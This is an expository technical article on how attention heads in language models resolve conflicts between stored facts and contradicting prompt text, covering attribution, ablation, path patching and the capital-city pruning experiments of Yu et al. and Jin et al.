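# How attention heads behave when context contradicts a language model's stored knowledge

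## Stored knowledge, supplied text and the work of an attention head

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and stores many facts in them. For example, a current model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without any other text. Many applications also put text before the question, such as a search result, a manual or a document fetched by a retrieval system. This text usually agrees with the facts stored in the weights, but sometimes it doesn't, because the document is newer than the training data, mistaken or forged.

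A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, without supporting text in the prompt. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt states, including any retrieved documents. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two give incompatible answers to the same question. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example, in which the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" precedes the question "What is the capital of France?" "Paris" is the memory answer, which is stored in the weights, and "Rome" is the context answer. The model forms its prediction at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position.

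A model keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and only attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. The word "Rome" can therefore influence the answer position only through attention heads. However, a head that is active during a conflict did not necessarily determine the answer, since other parts of the model may have produced it.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The France case is a context-memory conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved documents contradict each other, and in an intra-memory conflict, a model gives different answers to different phrasings of one question. Nearly all the work on heads concerns context-memory conflict.

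### How researchers build a conflict

Natural conflicts are rare and hard to label, so researchers create them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the usual method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, found the passage containing the answer, and replaced every mention of it, usually with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917 became one about a declaration of war on Taiwan. Human graders found 84 percent of the replacements fluent, against 98 percent of the original passages, so a model's response to an altered passage may partly be a reaction to odd text.

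A model can then give the original answer, the substitute or something else. Longpre and colleagues summarised the first two in a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes. For a T5 model (a text generator of that period) that they had trained on the Natural Questions dataset, the ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers never occurred there. Adding altered passages to the training data brought the first figure down to 2.6 percent. These were small models with special training, and their rates are history. What carries over is that the balance between the two sources depends on how a model was trained, and is no fixed property of the architecture.

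Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in view. A model can do this by reading the passage, without having stored the answer, and then the altered passage contradicts no stored knowledge. This limitation matters for everything built on their design, and the ratio of 1.5 percent on unfamiliar answers may partly reflect it. Jin and colleagues avoided it by first asking for each country's capital with no supporting text. They kept only the countries for which the model answered correctly, which showed that it had stored the answer, and then inserted a false capital.

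Memory answers that pass the filter still vary in strength. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a regression on conflicts that explicitly involve the trained answer, in which each one-unit increase in log popularity lowers the odds of a model following the context by 31 to 40 percent. "Paris" and the capital of a small island state can therefore be quite different tests, even if both pass the filter.

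As a control, Longpre and colleagues also replaced "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", which changes the passage but not the answer. Their model still gave an answer that was neither name at least 15 percent of the time, so editing a passage can change a model's answer even when the edit creates no conflict.

### The residual stream and one attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers. Each layer has a block of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. GPT-2 XL, the older model in which Jin and colleagues did much of their work, has 1,200 heads in all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the description that most later studies use. At every token there is a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the token itself, and every head and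 every feed-forward layer adds something to it. Writing $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$ on entry to a layer, and $o_i^h$ for the output of head $h$, one layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The feed-forward layer (FFN) processes each token separately. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that researchers often treat it as a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers the addition of an associated fact. The equations, like those in most analyses, omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.

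A head does two separate jobs. It determines which earlier tokens to draw on, and it determines what to take from them. For the first job, the head turns the vector at token $i$ into a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ and the vector at each available token $j$ into a key $k_j = x_j W_K$. It then compares them:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

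Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The number $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The weights from one token sum to 1, and a head cannot draw on later tokens, which is why the sum stops at $i$. For the second job the head transforms each source vector and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O.$$

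This vector $o_i$ is the head output, which is what one head produces at one token. The form with $f$ comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), apart from constant terms. Code usually joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which hides each head's contribution. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives exactly the same result as adding a separate vector from each head. Single-head attribution depends on that equivalence.

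The model gives each token $y$ in its vocabulary a score, or logit, of $u_y \cdot x_N^{\text{final}}$, where $x_N^{\text{final}}$ is the residual stream at the answer position after the last layer and $u_y$ is a fixed vector for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

The equations allow attention heads to contribute to the memory answer as well as the context answer, so the memory answer can't be attributed to the feed-forward layers alone. $W_V$ and $W_O$ are also weights, and a head that draws on the word "France" can add a vector pointing towards "Paris". This can happen because training has shaped $f$ that way, or because an earlier feed-forward layer has already put the capital into the vector for "France".

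### Copying with induction heads

The induction head is the best-understood mechanism by which a model copies an answer from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties and tests for them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). Given a sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely to come next.

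Induction takes two heads in different layers. At each token, the head in the earlier layer adds information about the previous token, so the residual stream at "Rome" contains information about "is". When "is" appears again later in the prompt, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Rome" and raises the score of "Rome".

This strict rule is enough to copy "Rome" in the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". It fails when the prompt ends in a question and the label "A:", because nothing before "Rome" matches the last token. Copying then needs a looser rule. Olsson and colleagues propose that heads of the same family also do "fuzzy" matching, where the earlier passage can be similar rather than identical. Their evidence for the wider role of induction heads comes from 34 models and more than 50,000 removals of single heads. They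 describe this evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, and mainly correlational for large models.

Later work has added causal evidence from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. As a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. These models are still small by current standards, and the task had no stored answer competing with the pattern.

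### Three observations on one toy head

Researchers who want to know what a head did in a conflict can look at its attention weights, at the length (norm) of its output, or at its direct logit attribution, the amount its output adds directly to the score of a given answer token. For a head at the answer position $N$ this last quantity is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(y) = u_y \cdot o_N = \sum_j \alpha_{N,j}\; u_y \cdot f(x_j).$$

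The right-hand side splits the contribution by source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split to separate the effects of different parts of a prompt.

A head small enough to compute by hand shows the difference. Let the residual stream have two dimensions, with $u_{\text{Rome}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{Paris}} = (0, 1)$. At the answer position, the head compares its query with three source tokens, "France", "is" and "Rome", and gets scores of 1, 0 and 3. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. By the first observation, this head attends mostly to "Rome".

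Now let the head transform the sources as follows: $f(\text{France}) = (0, 1)$, $f(\text{is}) = (0, 0)$ and $f(\text{Rome}) = (-2, 0)$. Its output is

$$o_N = 0.11 \times (0, 1) + 0.84 \times (-2, 0) \approx (-1.69,\ 0.11).$$

The head lowers the score of "Rome" by 1.69 and raises that of "Paris" by 0.11. Suppose the rest of the model has given "Rome" a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 3. With the head's contribution the scores are 2.31 and 3.11, and the model answers "Paris". Reversing one sign, so that $f(\text{Rome}) = (2, 0)$, turns the same head into a copier:

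| | Suppressing head | Copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on "Rome" | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Norm of the head output | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Direct contribution to "Rome" | −1.69 | +1.69 |
| Probability of "Rome" against "Paris" | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Attention weight and norm cannot distinguish these two heads. Some heads in trained models attend to a word and lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes heads that do this to a false answer in the prompt. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head in a model that places digits in a grid. The head attends to the digits already in a column and lowers their scores for the column's other cells.

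Attention weights can also misrepresent how much a token contributes. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator token between paragraphs drew very large weights but contributed little, because its transformed vector $f(x)$ was short. The vector tended to be shorter in heads that gave the token more weight, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Elhage and colleagues describe such tokens as a kind of resting position for a head that has found no match. Measuring the norm corrects this error but, as the table shows, doesn't capture direction. Attention weights can also understate a head's role. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) finds that scoring heads by attention works for those that copy an answer word for word but misses those that transform what they attend to. These cases are part of a longer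 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

Of the three measures, direct logit attribution is the most informative about which answer a head favours, but it has limits. Contributions add up in scores, not in probabilities, because softmax is not linear. *TPA* (2025) gives this reason for moving its head attributions to scores. The toy head shifts the gap between the answers by 1.80 in favour of "Paris" whatever the other components do, but if they had put "Rome" ahead by ten points instead of one, the same shift would hardly have changed the probability. The measure also misses indirect effects. The earlier head in an induction pair may add nothing to the score of "Rome", but the later head would not find "Rome" without it.

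A memory head is one that a study finds to favour the memory answer, and a context head is one that it finds to favour the context answer. The label can depend on how the study sorts heads. The suppressing toy head is a context head when sorted by attention but a memory head when sorted by direct logit attribution. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* points out that the labels name a head's dominant function, not its only one.

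### Three interventions

Observation alone cannot show what would have happened without the head. For that, researchers change its output and run the rest of the model again. If $F$ is the quantity of interest, such as the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris", the effect of replacing a head output $o$ by another vector $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o).$$

Zhang and colleagues give this form for patching and ablation alike, and scaling fits it too. The interventions differ in the choice of $\tilde{o}$.

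Scaling multiplies the head's output by $\lambda$. For the suppressing toy head, the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" is $1 - 1.80\lambda$. The model answers "Rome" when $\lambda$ is below about 0.55 and "Paris" at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$, the probability of "Rome" drops to 0.07.

Ablation replaces a head's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, and the choice can matter a good deal. Setting the toy head's output to zero puts "Rome" ahead by 1. If the head's average output over many prompts were $(-0.5, 0)$, using that average instead would put "Rome" ahead by only 0.5. Zeroing also removes whatever the head adds on every prompt, with or without a conflict, and later layers may depend on it. In a real model, ablating a head can also change what other components do. McDougall and colleagues studied this self-repair, in which later heads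 partly make up for the missing one, so ablation can understate what the head was doing.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a clean prompt contains "The capital of France is Paris" and a corrupted prompt has "Rome" in place of "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the model returns to "Paris", that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean one, and if "Paris" is lost, the clean output was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads could supply the answer alone, patching in one clean output restores the answer, but corrupting only one head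 leaves it unchanged.

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream, including what later heads attend to. Path patching restricts the patch's effect to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) replaces the output of one head and holds all other heads at their original values, while the feed-forward layers and normalisation recompute. It then calculates the scores from the final residual stream. The change in the scores is the head's effect through routes that pass through no other head. This measure is broader than direct logit attribution because it includes the feed-forward layers' response to the patch.

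### Where to look and what to compare

A study of how heads behave under conflict also has to choose a token at which to measure them. One candidate is the contradicting token in the context, "Rome" in the France prompt. If the question comes after the context, a head's output at "Rome" cannot depend on the question, because heads cannot draw on later tokens. At that point, the model has processed "The capital of France is" followed by a word other than "Paris", the completion its weights favor. A distinctive head output there might be a response to conflict, but it might equally be a response to any improbable word.

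At the answer position, the question, context and stored associations all feed into one prediction, and researchers can measure a head's direct effect on the choice between "Rome" and "Paris". Most experiments that remove or scale heads measure the outcome at this position.

The third place is the text the model generates. A model may write several sentences and assert in one of them that Rome is the capital of France. It chooses the word "Rome" from the residual stream at the preceding token. Head outputs at "Rome" itself are computed only afterwards, when the model processes the word to predict the next one, so they can reflect the claim or shape its continuation but cannot have caused the word.

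A conflict position is a token that researchers label as involving a knowledge conflict. Which tokens qualify depends on the labelling rule. They could be just the altered word in a passage, or every word of a generated sentence that a grader marks as contradicting a source.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of token. One design compares the same head's output at the same position in two prompts, for example the same question after "The capital of France is Rome" and after "The capital of France is Paris". Only one word differs, so any difference in output must come from that word, although the false version is also less expected. A prompt with no context is a weaker baseline because it is also shorter and contains nothing to copy.

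The other design compares tokens at conflict positions with the remaining tokens in the same text. One such measure is activation drift, the share of a layer's heads that are strongly active at conflict positions minus the share at non-conflict positions. This design suits long generated answers, for which no matched second prompt exists. But the two groups of tokens also differ in vocabulary, grammar and place in the text, and head activity varies with these too. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector. Disputed claims tend to involve names, dates and numbers, which are rarer than the words around them, so the two groups could differ in head activity even in a text that contradicts nothing the model has stored.

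## Scaling and removing heads in the capital-city experiments

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested whether changing one attention head could switch a model's answer between the capital it had stored and a false one in the prompt. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" A year later, Jin and colleagues used the same design but changed large sets of heads instead of one. Their paper introduced the claim that separate groups of heads supply the stored answer and the answer given in the prompt.

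Both studies create the conflict by putting a wrong capital in the prompt, so the conflict label applies to the whole prompt rather than to individual tokens. Their models have between 70 million and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers below describe older models.

### Term frequency

Yu and colleagues first let each model write a full sentence in answer to the prompt. When the prompt gave London as Poland's capital, they counted a sentence containing "London" as a context answer and one containing "Warsaw" as a memory answer. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents, so the researchers could also count how often each country and city appeared in the training data. They used these counts to sort the prompts into ten groups of about 6,300.

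Models gave the memory answer more often for countries whose names were more frequent. This may partly reflect what the models had learned, because the prompts covered every country, including those whose capital a small model may never have stored. Models also gave the context answer less often when the false capital was a common name such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir. This result is easier to interpret because the researchers paired each false capital with all the other countries. The outcome of a conflict therefore depends on which false answer the prompt contains, as well as on how well the model knows the true one. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave more memory answers, and the increase appeared first for the most frequent countries.

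### Scaling one head in Pythia-1.4B

To find influential heads, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the model gave the context answer and 100 on which it gave the memory answer. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they computed direct logit attribution for both cities and subtracted one from the other. The heads' contributions varied between prompts, but some heads consistently pushed towards one kind of answer. The researchers then scaled each of these heads and kept the ones whose scaling changed the most answers.

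The paper's memory head is head 7 in layer 15, or 15.7 for short. The context head is in layer 19, but the paper gives its number as 14, 12 and 4 in different places.

Without intervention, Pythia-1.4B gave the context answer on 26 percent of all prompts, the memory answer on 43 percent, and neither city on the remaining 31 percent. When the researchers multiplied the value vectors of head 15.7 by a negative number, which scales the head's output by the same factor, context answers rose to 86.2 percent (88 percent in the abstract) and memory answers fell to 4 percent. Frequency also no longer affected the answers.

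The other interventions had smaller effects. Scaling up head 15.7 raised memory answers only to 50 percent. Scaling up the context head added about 12 percentage points to context answers but took about 20 from memory answers, so some of the lost memory answers were replaced by answers that matched neither memory nor context. The researchers suggest that attention heads alone may not be enough to promote the memory answer, because feed-forward layers also store facts.

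The paper gives the negative factor as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another. Either value reverses the head's push towards the memory answer, whereas removing the head would only eliminate that push. For the suppressing toy head from the previous section, removal puts "Rome" ahead by 1, and a factor of −0.7 puts it ahead by 2.26. The Pythia experiment therefore shows that one head has enough influence to change the answer, but not that this head produced "Warsaw" at its normal strength.

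Scaling also changed the wording of the answers. Before the intervention, 7,961 of them began with the pattern "The capital of Poland is". Afterwards 57,440 did, over 90 percent of the total, and 92 percent of these gave the context answer. This opening repeats the start of the prompt's false statement word for word, which is the situation in which an induction head copies the next word.

The 86.2 percent could therefore have another explanation. Negative scaling may have made the model less likely to start its answer with a place name. The model would then start with "The" more often, and ordinary copying would lead it to "London". In that case, head 15.7 influenced how the sentence began more than the choice between two cities. Yu and colleagues similarly propose that the model relies more on copying once the memory head is scaled down, and they say this needs further experiments.

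The weights of head 15.7 fit this explanation. The researchers split the head's $W_V W_O$ matrix into its main output directions and listed the words that each direction promotes. Many of the lists were geographical, including one that contained "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The context head's lists had no recognisable theme. Head 15.7 therefore looks like a head for geographical names, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't represent anything as general as truthfulness.

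If so, it should matter less for other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many subjects, such as one attributing Apple's A5 chip to Google. They kept only facts that the model got right without the false statement, and they reused the same heads and scaling factors. Scaling made both memory answers and context answers less common and invalid answers more common. With a different sample of capital questions, they also found a different memory head, 11.11. Scaling it had a similar effect on capitals, but the words it promotes were harder to interpret. At least two heads in this model can therefore serve as the memory head, and which one researchers find depends on the prompts they sample.

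### From whole layers to the answer position

Jin and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each, starting with larger components and working down to heads. They divided each prompt into six parts: the country, the relation ("the capital of") and the false capital in the context; the country and the relation in the question; and the last token.

In their first experiment, the researchers set to zero everything that either the attention blocks or the feed-forward layers added at one of these parts, about five neighbouring layers at a time. They then measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Zeroing the feed-forward layers had a large effect early in the model and little or none late in it. At the answer position, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers were crucial. The researchers' explanation is that early feed-forward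 layers add information to the vectors of words such as "France", and later attention heads carry it to the answer position.

The second experiment checked this by observation. At the answer position, the researchers converted the output of each attention block and feed-forward layer into scores for the whole vocabulary and noted whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. Attention blocks matched the answer far more often than feed-forward layers did, mostly in the upper half of GPT-2 XL (layers 24 to 48). The test misses components that raise the score of "Paris" without making it the top token, so feed-forward layers may contribute more to the answer than the comparison suggests.

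The third experiment traced the order in which information reaches the answer position. Over about nine neighbouring layers, the researchers zeroed every attention weight from that position to one part of the prompt. Blocking the relation in the question in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the original answer, as did blocking the country in the question in the layers after that. The answer position thus receives information first about what the question asks for and then about which country it concerns.

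The candidate answers arrive later, in the middle to late layers. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less probable. The country's name in the question also contributed, though less clearly.

So the model was retrieving its stored answer partly through a word in the misleading sentence. Attention to the context is therefore a poor measure of reliance on it. A head that attends to "The capital of France is Rome" may be copying "Rome", or it may be attending to "France" and retrieving the stored answer, "Paris".

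### A control with both capitals in the prompt

In their fourth experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement, "The capital of France is Paris", then a false one, "The capital of France is Rome", followed by the question. The model gave the memory answer 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent when it saw only the false statement.

Information from the question reached the answer position in the same order as before, but blocking attention showed that the model now copied "Paris" from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name.

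The control shows that a model can give the memory answer without retrieving it from its weights. "Paris" matches the stored fact, so someone counting answers would attribute it to the weights, but here the model copied the word from the prompt. This also complicates the labels for heads, because a head that copies cities from the context works against the memory answer when the prompt contains only "Rome" but can produce it when the prompt also contains "Paris".

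Something must still have made the model copy "Paris" and not "Rome". Jin and colleagues infer that a mechanism in the attention blocks distinguishes stored from external knowledge and selects between them. Stored knowledge may well guide this choice, since the result is so lopsided. However, their template puts the true statement first, so a preference for the earlier statement could also have contributed.

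### The gradient score

The fifth experiment ranked individual heads by a gradient score. For a target answer $y$, let $\mathcal{L}(y)$ be the model's loss, which is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The importance of head $h$ for that target is

$$I_h(y) = \mathbb{E}\left|\, o_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y)}{\partial o_h} \right|,$$

where $o_h$ is the head output and the average runs over prompts. The derivative measures how the loss responds to a very small change in the output. Multiplying it by the output gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the head were absent, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way to zero.

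Jin and colleagues then compared two targets. With $a_m$ for the memory answer and $a_c$ for the context answer, the scores are

$$S_m^h = I_h(a_m) - I_h(a_c), \qquad S_c^h = I_h(a_c) - I_h(a_m).$$

They computed $S_m$ on prompts where the model gave the memory answer and $S_c$ on prompts where it gave the context answer. Heads with high scores on either measure were mainly in the middle and late layers.

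The sixth experiment looked at what these heads add to the residual stream. The researchers took the 5 percent of heads with the highest $S_m$ as memory heads and the 5 percent with the highest $S_c$ as context heads, or 60 of each in GPT-2 XL. They drew another 5 percent at random for comparison. When they converted each head's output at the answer position into token scores, the highest-scoring token was more often the memory answer for memory heads and the context answer for context heads.

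Jin and colleagues concluded from this that a conflict arises where these two groups of heads deliver incompatible information, and that the groups may be "mutually exclusive" in their roles. The experiment supports a difference between the groups on average, but it is weaker evidence about any single head. The averages can differ even if many heads promote both answers, and the selection method allows the same head to be in both groups. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes the separation and reports that heads carry both contextual information and stored knowledge at once.

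The gradient score also discards direction, because its formula takes an absolute value. Suppose two heads in the same layer add exactly opposite vectors to the residual stream, one favouring "Paris" and the other "Rome". The slope of the loss is the same for both because they write to the same place, so the products in the formula differ only in sign and the two heads get identical scores. A high $S_m$ therefore means that the model's loss for the memory answer is especially sensitive to the head, but not necessarily that the head helps that answer.

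### Path patching

Jin and colleagues distrust the gradient score for a different reason, which is that it mixes the influence of the head being scored with that of other heads. Their method for controlling a model, PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing), uses path patching instead. To score heads for the context answer, they ran the model on a corrupted prompt, with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of "Rome". They then patched one head's output from that run into the run on the original prompt, keeping all other heads at their original outputs.

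The score of head $h$ is the resulting loss in the lead of the context answer:

$$S_c^h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big) - \big(P_h(a_c) - P_h(a_m)\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the model's output in the original run, and $P_h$ is its output with head $h$ patched. The paper uses probability notation but describes the change as a change in logits. The score for the memory answer swaps $a_c$ and $a_m$ and uses a different corrupted prompt, in which the placeholder replaces "France" in both the statement and the question while "Rome" stays.

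Unlike the gradient score, the context score keeps its sign. In the original run with the suppressing toy head, "Rome" is behind by 0.80. If the placeholder contributes nothing to the head's output, the patched output is (0, 0.11) and the scores are 4 and 3.11, so "Rome" is ahead by 0.89. The head's context score is $-0.80 - 0.89 = -1.69$. The copying version of the head scores $+1.69$.

The result depends on which word the researchers corrupt. A head scores zero if its output is the same on both prompts, however strongly that output affects the answer. For example, if a head copies whatever city follows "is", its output would hardly change when the placeholder replaces "France". Its memory score would be close to zero, although it pushes against "Paris" on every prompt. *APP* (2025), a study of faster path patching, describes heads in GPT-2 Small that behave the same way on clean and corrupted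 inputs, such as those that always attend to the previous token, and notes that some of these heads are still essential to the task.

### Pruning by path-patching score

PH3 sets the outputs of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. Jin and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest $S_m$ to raise the share of memory answers, and the heads with the lowest $S_c$ to raise the share of context answers. They used 200 development prompts to choose whether to remove 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 15 percent of heads, and 5 percent usually worked well.

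Pruning is a broader intervention than the patching used to score the heads. Patching holds all other heads fixed, so the patched head can affect the answer only through its output at the answer position. A change at an earlier token would need another head to carry it there. Pruning removes the head at every token, along with dozens of others, and allows the rest of the model's activations to change in response. A successful result therefore shows that the selected heads matter as a set, but doesn't confirm each head's score.

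Jin and colleagues computed the scores on the capital questions alone, then tested pruning on four other sets. One used the same false capitals, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten the short statement as a document. The others asked for the official language of a place, the country of a city and the continent of a country. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory before and after pruning heads to increase that percentage.

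| Model | Capitals | Capitals, as documents | Official language | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 → 97.9 | 47.2 → 93.3 | 42.2 → 74.4 | 37.2 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 53.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 → 93.3 | 43.1 → 76.5 | 41.5 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 58.9 | 43.2 → 75.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5 → 95.0 | 36.3 → 87.2 | 20.3 → 70.3 | 26.8 → 47.7 | 19.2 → 43.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2 → 93.4 | 46.6 → 2.8 | 8.8 → 75.6 | 26.5 → 56.3 | 4.3 → 29.3 |
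| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3 → 90.2 | 74.8 → 88.4 | 49.7 → 71.5 | 41.3 → 41.8 | 39.1 → 66.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 → 95.0 | 64.6 → 82.4 | 34.3 → 69.9 | 35.0 → 57.1 | 43.0 → 70.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 → 98.1 | 95.5 → 98.0 | 18.8 → 73.7 | 52.9 → 76.9 | 30.9 → 90.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6 → 86.3 | 74.6 → 91.5 | 1.6 → 71.2 | 26.2 → 47.7 | 5.6 → 11.9 |

For OPT-2.7B on documents, the paper reports the opposite of the intended effect, with memory answers falling to 2.8 percent and context answers rising to 87.6 percent. The two figures may have been swapped, since pruning had the intended effect on memory answers in every other case.

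The method works on capitals in all eight models. Pruning also carries over to official languages, where the average gain is about 44 points, the same as on capitals. The average gain on the Country set is only about 17 points. The share of answers from memory on that set rose from 37.2 to 50.9 percent in GPT-2 XL and hardly changed in Pythia-6.9B.

Jin and colleagues interpreted the transfer as a sign that they had found universal memory and context heads. By contrast, the single head that Yu and colleagues found affected capitals but failed on CounterFact. The two results may be compatible, because all of the sets in the table concern geography, and heads that specialise in geographical names could produce the same transfer. The uneven results on countries and continents also suggest that the useful heads differ somewhat between relations, even within geography.

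*CUB* (2025), a later benchmark of techniques for controlling how models use context, also varied the pruned set. It located the heads on CounterFact, then tuned the number to prune separately for each dataset and each direction.

Before pruning, LLaMA2-7B gave the memory answer on 46.3 percent of the capital questions when the false capital came in a short statement, and on 95.5 percent when it came in a document. This change of format made a bigger difference than most of the pruning did. The trend towards memory answers in larger models does not hold generally. LLaMA2-13B gave more memory answers than LLaMA2-7B on capitals, but fewer on official languages, with 1.6 percent compared with 18.8 percent for LLaMA2-7B.

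### Ranking by sensitivity against ranking by effect

As a baseline, Jin and colleagues repeated the pruning with the gradient score in place of path patching. They also tried simply instructing the model to rely on its memory, or on the context, and ignore the other. Averaged over the eight models, the results on capitals were:

| Method | Memory answers, when trying to raise them | Context answers, when trying to raise them |
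|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8% | 85.3% |
| Pruning by gradient score | 72.1% | 55.5% |
| Pruning by path patching | 93.7% | 88.8% |

Gradient pruning increased memory answers, though much less than path patching did. It barely increased context answers, and in some models it reduced them. In Pythia-12B, pruning intended to increase context answers cut them from 40.3 to 19.6 percent. Memory answers stayed at about 59 percent, so the model replaced the lost context answers with answers that matched neither context nor memory. Removing the heads evidently damaged the model's ability to copy "Rome" without making "Paris" any more likely.

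This is expected of a score that measures sensitivity. A head can have a large influence on the loss because it supports an answer, because it opposes it, or because both answers depend on it. Raising one answer requires removing only the heads that oppose it, but the gradient score takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show which heads those are. Even with its sign, the slope can mislead, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while pruning reduces the head's output to zero.

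The comparison doesn't show how much each of these problems contributes, or how much comes from the interference between heads that Jin and colleagues blame, because the two methods differ in several ways, including the use of a corrupted prompt. The gradient score was slightly better than path patching in LLaMA2-13B on the Country set, and clearly better on the Continent set, with 30.7 percent memory answers against 11.9. Still, the overall result is a strong reason not to assume that sensitive heads favour a particular answer.

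The row for instructions shows that telling a model to use the context raised context answers almost as much as path patching did. In GPT-2 XL it raised them more, to 87.5 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for path patching. Combining the two brought the average rate of context answers to about 98 percent. Telling a model to use its memory backfired, and memory answers in GPT-2 XL fell from 59.2 to 12.5 percent. Pruning could raise memory answers, which these simple instructions didn't do.

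### Retrieved passages and the cost of pruning

Jin and colleagues also tried pruning on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, giving the model five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They measured recall of the correct answer, which shows whether the model used the passages well but not how it resolved a contradiction. Pruning 3 percent of heads raised recall from 45.6 to 52.2 percent in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8 to 58.6 in GPT-J and from 51.4 to 55.4 in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The paper reports a gain of 6.2 points, which includes the effect of adding an instruction to use the context. Gradient pruning made almost no difference.

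Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are deliberately simple, with one short fact and little or no irrelevant text, and don't require the model to reason from the context and its stored knowledge together. They add that the heads they remove may have other functions, such as relating distant parts of a text, and that they did not measure how pruning affects a model's other abilities.

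Some of the reported figures suggest that pruning heads can worsen a model's answers. In GPT-2 XL, pruning 5 percent of heads instead of 3 lowered recall on Natural Questions from 52.2 to 49.4 percent. On the Continent set, pruning OPT-1.3B to increase context answers instead reduced them from 80.8 to 44.1 percent. Memory answers also fell, to 1.6 percent, so more than half of the model's answers matched neither the prompt nor its stored knowledge.

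## Heads that suppress the copied answer

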